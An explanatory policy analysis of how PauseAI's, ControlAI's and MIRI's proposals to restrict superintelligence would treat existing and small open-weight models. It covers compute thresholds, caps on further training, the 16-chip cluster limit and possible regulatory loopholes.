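# How plans to restrict advanced AI treat existing and smaller open models

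## Which plans would restrict AI, and how can an open model fall outside them?

An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Several advocacy groups want governments to halt, license or ban the development of the most powerful AI. They worry mainly about superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans across cognitive tasks. Their proposed rules aim mostly at very large projects, but some of the wording could still affect a student who adapts a small model on one graphics card, or a firm that hosts a two-year-old model. Whether it does depends on which activities each rule covers and what it excludes.

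### Weights, training and FLOP

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a short program that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. The numbers start as random values. During training, software has the model predict text, measures the error, and slightly adjusts every parameter to reduce it, repeating this many millions of times. The first and usually largest training run, called pre-training, uses a huge, general collection of text. Post-training then trains the model to follow instructions, to reason, or to do one job well. Fine-tuning is a common kind of post-training that anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can do.

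People who want to regulate training need some way to measure it. Most use FLOP, floating-point operations, which is the total count of arithmetic steps in a run (not the speed of the machine). A standard estimate for language models is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Passing a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, only that fraction goes into the formula.

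A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, measured in FLOP, above which a rule applies. Drafters favour compute because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and because training uses specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, which inspectors can track. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals then in circulation in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found thresholds that differed by up to a factor of ten thousand. Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, and Akash Wasil had suggested 10^21 FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10^23, Robert Trager and colleagues 10^24, and PauseAI 10^25. The 8-billion-parameter model in the example exceeds the first two thresholds but not the other two.

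Scholefield and colleagues also report that researchers disagree about which computing to count. Some would count only pre-training, while others would add post-training and even running the model. The choice matters in practice for open models, because outsiders do much of the post-training in many separate places, and the original developer may never hear of it.

### The groups and their texts

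The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a campaigning movement, in Utrecht in May 2023. It reports an organised presence in more than 15 countries and total funding of about $600,000. It publishes its proposal as a web page of demands, which it revises from time to time. The headline demand in PauseAI (2024) was a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. In PauseAI (2025), the headline no longer mentioned GPT-4 and the demand was for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". Under PauseAI (2026), a large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of even a safe superhuman system.

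ControlAI is a non-profit that focuses on lawmakers. It began in Britain and, according to Fortune (2026), is also active in Germany, Canada and the United States. *A Narrow Path* (2024), its long plan by Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, proposes measures including licences for AI developers. The Direct Institutional Plan (2025) is a campaign to put policies against superintelligence directly before legislators. ControlAI then wrote a bill for the UK with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill* announcement.

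The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has studied the dangers of superhuman AI for longer than either of the others has existed. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanied it on the website If Anyone Builds It. The treaty's drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and they call their numbers guesses. In November, MIRI's technical governance team published a fuller text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The two texts overlap heavily. Their largest difference is that a council of fifteen states would be in charge under the treaty, and the United States and China under the later agreement.

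| Text | Date | Kind of text | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's proposal | October 2024, with later versions in February 2025 and April 2026 | Campaign demand | No government has adopted it |
| ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* | 2024 | Policy plan | Published as advocacy |
| ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan | 2025 | Campaign plan | In use in ControlAI's lobbying |
| ControlAI's UK bill | 2026 | Model legal text, now a private member's bill | Before the House of Commons since September 2026 |
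| MIRI's draft treaty | 2025 | Model legal text, offered as an illustration | No state has sponsored it |
| MIRI's fuller agreement | November 2025 | Model legal text with commentary | In a conference's proceedings since July 2026 |

Only the UK bill has reached a parliament. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking for support, but the government had already declined to give it, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were instead exploring narrower measures on national security risks.

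The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November, but it probably did not take place. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a separate debate, which the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake opened on 19 November, as the first in the chamber on the subject. Bills of this type very rarely become law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI released its draft before Sobel introduced the bill, so the wording MPs debate could differ from that draft.

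MIRI's agreement is further from reaching any legislature, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have drafted a US bill that would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator is in place, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office.

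### Four points at which a rule can apply

Different people may train, publish, host, run, and modify a model. A legislature can regulate any of these activities without the others, and the plans differ a good deal in which ones they would regulate.

All three groups focus mostly on training. MIRI would require approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. PauseAI would have an international agency approve new training runs above a certain size, well below its GPT-4 threshold.

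It is less clear whether the plans would restrict publishing a model's weights, because they refer to "deployment" instead. PauseAI wants the agency to approve deployments, and ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make deploying a superintelligent system an offence. Neither text defines deployment. In the industry, the word ordinarily means making a model available for use, which seems to include uploading weights to a public website. A lawyer could also argue that a file on a server is not deployed until somebody runs it. Which reading applies matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a company can switch off its own service but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

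The ControlAI draft covers hosting and running a model through a separate offence of "operating" a superintelligent system. MIRI's agreement would affect both indirectly, by requiring any cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (an NVIDIA chip common in AI data centres) to be kept in a monitored facility, whatever it was used for. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares this limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A person could therefore be free to use a particular open model but not to run it at scale on private machines.

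Modifying a model usually means training it further, so rules on training tend to cover modification too. In the If Anyone Builds It treaty, fine-tuning counts as a training run. The drafters add that any training on an AI created before the treaty took effect counts as post-training, for which the ban starts at a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Most hobby projects would use far less. For example, fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take about 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly 1/2,000 of the threshold.

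### Four ways for a model to fall outside

The plainest way for a model to fall outside a plan is a written exemption. PauseAI states that its pause does not target narrow systems such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. The If Anyone Builds It treaty would let its executive council authorise exemptions, by a two-thirds vote, for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the agency's director-general considers safe. None of these activities would be exempt until the council voted.

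Models trained below a compute threshold don't need anyone's permission. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without oversight. A weakness of this exemption is that the director-general could change the thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would last thirty days before the council had to confirm it.

A threshold can also be based on capability. ControlAI's UK draft sets no FLOP figure and defines a superintelligent system as one that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. No small open model comes close to that description. However, this test is much harder to apply in advance than a FLOP limit, because a developer can estimate FLOP before a training run but can only guess at capabilities. MIRI's treaty also contains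 a definition based on capability (an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity), but it links that definition to numerical limits. The authorities would presume that any unauthorised development over those limits was aimed at superintelligence.

A start date protects what people did before it. ControlAI's UK draft would come into force three months after Royal Assent, and training that ended before then could not be an offence under it. Running a system after that date could be an offence, however old the weights are. Protecting continued use would take a grandfathering clause, which keeps whatever already existed legal, and the draft has none. This hardly matters for today's small models, which fall outside the draft's definition anyway, but it would matter for any published model that a court later judged to meet that definition.

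Finally, an open model can fall outside a plan that doesn't mention open models. ControlAI's draft has no clause on open-weight models, so nothing in it specifically forbids people from publishing ordinary ones. This exemption is weak because the draft also requires the home secretary to prescribe precautions for AI developers in proportion to the risk, and a future minister could use that power to write rules for open releases that Parliament never debated in detail. An omission from a campaign document offers even less protection, since the campaigners may not have considered the question.

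### Why a rule on training leaves published weights alone

Training takes weeks or months on a large cluster, and the FLOP total counts only the computation done in that time. Copying the resulting weights file adds nothing to the total. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, both over the line at which MIRI would ban new runs. Under such a ban, nobody could lawfully repeat that training, but someone who already had the weights could load them onto a computer without repeating it.

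Running a model uses so little computing power that limits on training don't help detect it. Each token of output takes about two operations per parameter, so a thousand-token answer from the 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP. The original training run used as much computing power as about 45 billion such answers. An inspector looking for huge training jobs in data centres will not notice someone chatting with a model on a laptop, and a rule on training alone would not cover that use.

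Scher and colleagues at MIRI chose this division deliberately, because they want to halt development before anyone trains a system that is dangerous merely to run. Once such a system existed, they argue, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures than their agreement contains. By that reasoning, published weights stay unrestricted because nobody has yet released a model that dangerous.

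## Could people keep using, sharing and modifying open models already released?

Under MIRI's draft agreement, people could keep running any open-weight model that existed when the agreement took effect, however much computing power was used to train it. The wording would also let them share it, but they could train it further only up to a cap. PauseAI's October 2024 proposal and ControlAI's UK bill have no rule for existing models, so officials would have to infer one from clauses about other matters.

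### MIRI's cap on further training

According to Scher and colleagues, by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, the limit MIRI proposes for new training runs. They expect many of these models to be openly available by the time an agreement takes effect. They concede that stopping people from using the models is not feasible, but think governments could stop people from modifying them heavily. That seems right, since large modifications take many chips and a long time, and inspectors can find chips more easily than files.

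The agreement defines post-training broadly enough to include any further training of an existing model. Such training is capped at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model. Under a narrower definition, a company could resume pre-training a powerful existing model with another 9 × 10^23 FLOP and argue that it had stayed within the limit for new runs.

No article grants a right to use old models. The articles restrict training, chips and research, but deliberately leave out running and copying old weights. The paper doesn't discuss whether a website may keep hosting the files. It also suggests that the United States work with China on standards for open model weights, to reduce the risk of biological and similar weapons. Such standards could affect publishing, but the one-line suggestion doesn't indicate whether old models would have to meet them.

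The cap leaves room for a fair amount of training. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, the largest group of chips that could stay unmonitored, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, assuming they use a fast, low-precision number format and reach half their peak speed. At that rate, they would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days. That is enough to train the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example on about 2 trillion more tokens, or a seventh of its original training data.

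However, only the first week of those 73 days would be unsupervised. Above 10^22 FLOP, the government of the country concerned must report the training code, the data and the expected FLOP in advance. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and the run may use only methods on an approved list. The treaty on If Anyone Builds It was milder, because it left the decision to an international agency and counted 30 days without a reply as approval.

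Inspectors from two governments seem unlikely to visit every start-up that owns a rack of H100s. For most small groups, the practical limit would probably be 10^22 FLOP, enough to train the 8-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens.

The drafters had models above 10^24 FLOP in mind when they set the cap, but the definition covers every model that predates the agreement, including tiny ones. Someone who wanted to put 5 × 10^23 FLOP into an old one-billion-parameter model could not do so, yet could apply to train a new model of the same size from scratch with the same amount. The agreement's technical body could exempt such cases.

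### Running a large old model on few chips

MIRI's 16-chip limit wouldn't stop a small group from running even a very large model. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total.

A company that needed more chips to serve many users could still own them and use them remotely in a monitored facility, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues list running old models among the permitted activities there, and give existing versions of ChatGPT as an example of a legitimate service. Inspectors would check that nobody was using the chips for large training runs. One method is to have the owner connect the chips with slow cables. The chips could then run models but not train large ones, because training, at least with the algorithms of 2025, needs much faster connections between chips.

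If no method gave inspectors enough assurance, the agreement would require the owner to switch the chips off. A lawful service running a lawful model could therefore close because verification technology was not good enough.

Only countries that joined the agreement could operate large AI clusters. A country that later withdrew would have to show that it could no longer deploy "systems above the Agreement thresholds", which, read literally, includes DeepSeek-R1. People there could presumably still run smaller models on their own machines, since nobody would be able to stop them.

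### What PauseAI and ControlAI leave unsaid

The Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group, has promised to exempt existing open models, but PauseAI's proposal and ControlAI's bill contain no such promise.

PauseAI's October 2024 proposal would require an international agency to approve "new training runs" of models above a certain size, with a billion parameters given as an example. The word "new" implies that past training wouldn't need approval, and nothing in the proposal asks anyone to withdraw or delete a model. But a student who fine-tunes a downloaded model with 8 billion parameters is arguably starting a new training run above that size, and the proposal doesn't exempt runs that use little compute. The agency would also approve deployments, and it is unclear whether uploading a three-year-old model to a new website counts as one. PauseAI probably had AI companies in mind rather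 than students, and it could settle both questions by adding a sentence on each.

PauseAI's proposal mentions existing models only once. PauseAI notes that some new techniques for running models could drastically change what people can do with existing ones, and it would consider limiting the publication of such techniques. Those limits make sense only if the old models remain in circulation. A separate demand would make developers liable for crimes that people commit with their systems. The demand has no start date, so a developer who published weights years ago, and cannot recall them, might be liable for a crime committed next year. That risk would give developers a reason to take down their official copies even if no rule required it.

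ControlAI proposed a licensing system in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* before it wrote its bill. Developers who wanted to build on or modify a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be approved automatically if they did not significantly upgrade the model's capabilities. A model released before the system began would not be a licensed model. It is unclear from the brief whether anyone could modify such a model freely, or whether nobody could build on it until its original developer obtained a licence, which could be difficult if that developer was abroad or had lost interest. The proposal would also let the regulator's board order the shutdown of models, with no exception for old ones.

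The UK bill could affect people who modify open models. Today's small open models are far from meeting its definition of superintelligence, but the bill also covers what ControlAI calls precursor skills. These are the abilities to break into computer systems, manipulate people, acquire money and develop dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human control. Work designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of these skills counts as facilitating the development of superintelligence, an offence with a maximum sentence of life in prison.

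The draft's section on precautions defines a material improvement as a meaningful increase in the AI system's own capacity. This wording compares the system before and after the work, regardless of what other systems can already do. A security firm that fine-tunes an old open model to autonomously find and exploit weaknesses in its clients' networks could therefore violate the draft's rules, even if the result is much weaker than what anyone can rent from a large AI company. The draft does not accept as a defence that the work was meant to be beneficial or was a by-product of other research. A prosecutor might well choose not to charge the firm, but the firm would be relying on the prosecutor's judgement.

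ControlAI's draft could also stop someone from using an old model that nobody has modified. The home secretary could issue an emergency direction to anyone who operates a system whose precursor skills are approaching a level that threatens national security, even if that person has broken no rule. Each direction would bind only the person who receives it. It could last up to six months, and the home secretary could renew it after explaining the reasons to Parliament. After a conviction, a court would have to order the destruction of the weights involved in the offence, including copies and derivatives. In practice, neither power would reach copies held abroad or by people not involved.

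### Why spare old models?

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for leaving old models in use, and the reasons support different rules. The first, which they give specifically for open models, is that a ban on use would not work. The second is that they judge the models not very dangerous. As of August 2025, they write, existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. The third is political. They describe the agreement as a balance between political viability and effectiveness, and they present continued use of AI chips as an incentive for countries to join.

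The difficulty of enforcing a ban cannot be why the agreement tolerates old closed models, since companies such as OpenAI could quickly switch those off. It doesn't fully explain the tolerance of open models either, because governments could forbid websites to host certain weights. Copies would survive, but most people would no longer come across them. PauseAI would take a similar approach to dangerous algorithms, suppressing them as states suppress illegal pornography. MIRI's drafters reason similarly about their proposed ban on research, expecting most researchers to obey the law even though nobody can watch them all.

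The case for tolerating already released models therefore rests mainly on the judgement that they are fairly safe, which is also the reason most likely to stop being true. The drafters were judging the models of August 2025, and developers have released much stronger open ones since. If merely running a published model did become dangerous, the fact that it can't feasibly be recalled would be a problem and no longer a reason to tolerate it.

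MIRI's agreement sets a limit below the largest existing models but lets people keep all of them. This exemption is unusual compared with the arms treaties MIRI cites to justify a limit below what companies already build. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads.

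### Which models count as old?

The cut-off in MIRI's agreement is the day it enters into force. Treaties can take years to reach that point after signature, and START took three. Models finished before the cut-off would stay legal to run at any size, but making one afterwards could be illegal, so developers would have a strong incentive to train as much as possible before the deadline. ControlAI's bill creates a smaller version of the same problem, because it would take effect three months after Royal Assent.

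An earlier cut-off, such as the date of signature, would remove the reward for rushing, but people who downloaded a model in good faith between the two dates might later be unable to use it lawfully. MIRI's draft doesn't discuss this choice or define when a model has been "created". Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and a copy saved the night before the deadline might count as an existing AI. If it did, the rest of that run would be post-training with a cap of 10^23 FLOP; otherwise, the developer could argue for the higher limit.

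Someone would also have to establish when a model was trained, which its weights don't reliably show. This hardly matters for well-known open models, because thousands of people downloaded them on a known date and anyone can check a file's digital fingerprint against the published original's. But a fine-tuned version has a different fingerprint, and a model that a company kept private has no public history. A developer could therefore train a new model illegally and pass it off as an old one from its archive.

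MIRI's agreement has no procedure for proving a model's age. It relies on keeping track of chips, on the theory that nobody could then train a large new model without inspectors noticing. This would work less well at the start than later, because countries would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find and register their large clusters. At the speeds the drafters assume, a thousand H100s could perform about 10^25 FLOP in that time, ten times the threshold for the ban on new training. The drafters are unsure how easily authorities could find a cluster of that size.

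If a popular model-sharing site closes or removes its copies of a model, someone has to upload the weights again, and none of the three groups' proposals clearly allows this. MIRI's agreement and ControlAI's bill probably would, since neither restricts the publication of ordinary models. Under PauseAI's proposal, it would depend on what "deployment" means. A cautious company might not host old models until it knew whether it was allowed to.

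### How much can people change an old model?

A fixed cap such as MIRI's sets the same limit for all old models. Others have suggested a limit proportional to each model's original training compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose that fine-tuning should count towards a model's regulatory threshold once it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the model.

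They derive the figure from published data on how a language model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. The measured error varies by about 1% by chance, so they look for a fall of 2% to be reasonably sure that a model has really improved. In those data the error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, which gives:

compute needed ÷ original compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

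The smallest detectable increase is 14.4%, which is rounded up to 15%. The calculation concerns general text prediction, so it is a weak guide to narrow skills, which fine-tuning can improve with a much smaller increase.

The European Union already has a proportional rule for when someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes a "provider" under its AI Act, with duties such as documenting the model. The European Commission set out the rule in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, and the Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below that. The rule doesn't apply to the original developer, whose further training leaves it the same model for legal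 purposes, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains.

Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold for becoming a provider is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 for models that the law classes as posing systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. This fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. Based on DeepSeek-R1's estimated training compute, a modifier may use about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP before becoming a provider. Without an estimate, the limit is forty times lower, at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, if R1 is not in the systemic-risk class.

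| Original model | Original training (FLOP) | MIRI: ban on further training begins | Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning starts to count | EU: modifier becomes a provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter example | 7.2 × 10^23 | 10^23 (14% of original) | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 10^23 (2.5%) | 6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 10^23 (2%) | 7.5 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^24 |

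The consequences of exceeding the limits differ even more than the limits themselves. In Europe, someone who modifies a model beyond the threshold has to produce documents, which for most models need cover only the modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Under MIRI's agreement, the same person would be acting illegally. One advantage of MIRI's fixed cap is that it is strictest, in relative terms, for the most powerful models, where further training is most worrying. A proportional rule allows the owner of a very large model to do a very large amount of further training.

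All three rules would allow most fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For DeepSeek-R1, 1% is 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which MIRI would allow with approval, and 0.01% would need no approval. But compute is an imperfect guide to how much a model changes. Pistillo and Villalobos also mention a training method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of its pre-training compute. For R1, 0.1% would be 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which MIRI would allow without approval.

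A determined group could also split the training into many runs, because MIRI's cap applies to each run and the agreement has no rule for adding runs together. Sixteen H100s can complete about fifty runs a year of just under 10^22 FLOP each. If each run began where the last one ended, the model would receive almost 5 × 10^23 FLOP of extra training, five times the cap, without anyone having to ask for approval. An inspector could argue that the fifty runs were one, since the agreement defines a training run broadly as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. The agreement would also ban research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds, but stopping and restarting a run requires little research.

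Pistillo and Villalobos would close this gap by counting fine-tuning in aggregate. This rule is much harder to apply to open models, where strangers constantly build on each other's work, than to a single company. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Nobody keeps the records a regulator would need to add up all the training that went into a model and the earlier models it was built from.

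Merging models makes the records even less useful. People can average the weights of several fine-tuned versions of the same model, and the result sometimes combines their skills. Averaging two models with 8 billion parameters takes only a few tens of billions of operations, and it probably isn't a training run under MIRI's definition because it involves no learning or search. Ten groups could each fine-tune a copy of the same model on a different subject with just under 10^22 FLOP, then merge the results without anyone approaching a limit.

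None of these compute limits would prevent people from removing a model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, because doing so takes very little compute. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) argues that the people who modify other developers' models are so numerous and varied that regulating them directly could be impractical and could discourage useful work. It therefore favours requiring the original developers to reduce the risks of later modification, while keeping direct rules for modifiers in reserve. Such a requirement would come too late for weights that are already public. MIRI's drafters seem to accept this, since their main concern is superintelligence, and removing a small model's safeguards does not bring it closer to superintelligence.

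### Getting more out of an old model

Old models can also help people build new ones. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to as little as about a tenth. One of their examples is Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that was trained on outputs from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.

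Under MIRI's agreement, the student would be a new model, so the 10^24 FLOP limit would apply to its pre-training, and the teacher's training would not count. If the tenfold saving held, a developer could reproduce DeepSeek-R1's abilities with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP and have more than half the allowance left to improve on them. Inspectors could object, because a run of that size needs approval and they would see the training data. The agreement's technical body could also leave distillation off its list of approved methods, but nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP.

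The tenfold figure deserves some caution. Pistillo and Villalobos derive it partly from cases where the student has far fewer parameters than the teacher, and they assume that compute falls in proportion. In the experiment they plot in detail, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. They acknowledge that most of the underlying experiments were not meant to measure such savings. Even so, they suggest that regulators lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, or cover any student whose teacher exceeds the threshold. If MIRI's agreement adopted the second suggestion, it would cover every student of R1 or gpt-oss-120B, including very small ones.

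Developers can also enlarge an old model by adding new, untrained parameters and then training the result, which is called model expansion. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this takes 20% to 76% less compute than training a model of the larger size from scratch. At the top of that range, 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that would otherwise take about 4 × 10^24, roughly what R1 took. MIRI's agreement would allow 10^24 FLOP if the enlarged model counts as new, but only 10^23 if it is still "an AI created before" the agreement, which wouldn't leave much of a loophole. The definition supports either reading, and the drafters could easily add a line saying that an enlarged model doesn't count as new.

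Rules about training are hardest to apply to users who get better results from a model without training it. A model can often do better on a difficult problem if it produces many answers and a program picks the best one, or if it reasons at greater length before it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each answer can substitute for about 100 times more training compute. By that estimate, an old model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26. The gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and programming, where they continue for longer.

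A cap on modification doesn't affect methods that improve a model's answers without changing its weights. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to watch for new ways of prompting that make an old AI perform much better, and their ban on research would extend to better algorithms for running models. PauseAI has suggested restricting the publication of such techniques. These measures would come too late for methods that are already public, such as generating a thousand answers and choosing one. The main obstacle to that method would be the compute it needs. A group with sixteen H100s that used a thousand times more compute on each answer would get a thousandth as many answers, which might be plenty for a few hard problems but too few for a public service.

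## What would MIRI's draft agreement allow below its training limits?

Under MIRI's draft agreement, anyone could train a new model with less than 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. That is enough to train a model with a billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the consent of both the United States and China, and larger ones would be banned. No clause prohibits publishing the weights of a lawfully trained model, but the agreement's ban on some kinds of research could apply to a few releases.

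### The three bands for new models

A training run of 10^22 FLOP would cost roughly $10,000, based on the estimate in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars. Two definitions slightly narrow the unrestricted range. Developers can save time by training with less precise numbers, but every operation still counts in full, so they can't do more training within the limit. The definition of a training run also includes large-scale hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many versions of a model to find the settings that work best, so a lab that trained thirty trial versions might have to count the FLOP used for all of them.

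Many useful small models take more than 10^22 FLOP to train. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, would need approval. Either the American or the Chinese inspectors can refuse or demand changes. They can refuse because of poor access to the data, but the agreement doesn't limit them to any list of grounds, and it sets no deadline for their answer.

Once the training run starts, the agreement's technical body can ask for saved copies of the model, including the finished version, and can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. It also approves some small changes beforehand, which the developer can then make during the run. Handing over the weights is a small burden for a developer who plans to publish them anyway. Giving access to the training data may be harder, because many open-weight developers keep it private. Scher and colleagues try to protect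 this data by having staff view it under supervision and forbidding inspectors to take any of it away.

The technical body would also write the whitelist of techniques allowed in such runs, and could later change it. The draft defines AI methods very broadly, including a model's architecture, how a developer selects data and how it divides work between chips. MIRI expects the list to contain algorithms that existed before the agreement. If inspectors found a newer one in the training code, they would treat it as evidence of illegal research. A developer could still train new open models with up to 10^24 FLOP, using fresh data or covering neglected languages, but would have to use old methods.

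### Why 10^22 and 10^24?

The drafters would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute went into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Researchers can use formulas called "scaling laws" to predict how a model's error at guessing text falls as training compute grows, but a given level of error doesn't correspond to any particular ability. The formulas also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both have been improving quickly.

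The 10^24 FLOP training limit is a judgement. Scher and colleagues deliberately set it at about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP), an open-weight model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025. They don't expect models under the limit to be dangerous with the algorithms of mid-2025. Setting it below V3's compute also leaves some room for better algorithms, since MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after its publication in November 2025.

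MIRI calls its 10^24 FLOP limit a gamble that nobody could build superintelligence with that much compute and the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts. It argues for a low limit because the best models already seemed close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had said they could no longer rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it would be sensible to brake hard.

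That argument supports a low limit much better than it supports this particular one. A limit of 4 × 10^24 would also be far below the training compute of the largest models of 2025, and it would have let developers keep training open models like V3. MIRI accepts that a limit set too low would waste a huge amount of value, and says it isn't committed to these exact numbers, but Scher and colleagues kept the same two thresholds in the July 2026 conference version.

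Scher and colleagues set the lower threshold so that hobbyists could train small models without accidentally breaking the rules, and because models trained with about 10^22 FLOP had so far appeared harmless. They also wanted the technical body to see what developers could achieve with medium-sized runs, so that it would notice if algorithms were improving despite the research ban.

In the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's post about the thresholds, one commenter noted that existing laws set much higher ones, at 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53. The commenter sympathised with the proposal but expected politicians to find it extreme, and suspected that political feasibility had determined the existing figures. One of the MIRI authors agreed and replied that their post had concentrated on safety. MIRI's proposal is also stricter in what it does above the threshold,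 because a developer who exceeds the EU or California threshold takes on extra duties, while exceeding MIRI's upper threshold would be illegal.

Another commenter thought someone could possibly build superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP, a training run that one H100 could finish in about 27 hours. Governments could hardly enforce a limit that low, so the commenter wanted a plan that didn't depend on enforcing one. MIRI's main protection against this is its research ban, which aims to keep anyone from finding such a method. MIRI concedes in its post that it is also making a second gamble, that illegal research won't make 10^22 FLOP enough to build superintelligence. If it did, the freedom to train small models would be the agreement's weak point.

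### The 16-chip limit

The compute thresholds would be hard to enforce if people could keep large clusters in private, which is why the agreement limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. With 8-bit training at half of peak speed, 16 chips would perform about 1.58 × 10^16 useful operations per second:

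10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 631,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

Reaching 10^24 would take a hundred times as long, about two years. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions realistic but optimistic. Using 16-bit numbers would double both times.

| Number of H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP (approval needed above this) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (ban above this) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
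| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

Someone with 16 chips could use the whole unrestricted allowance in a week but would take extremely long to reach the banned range. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. By that estimate, reaching the limit would take about 50 to 160 ordinary machines.

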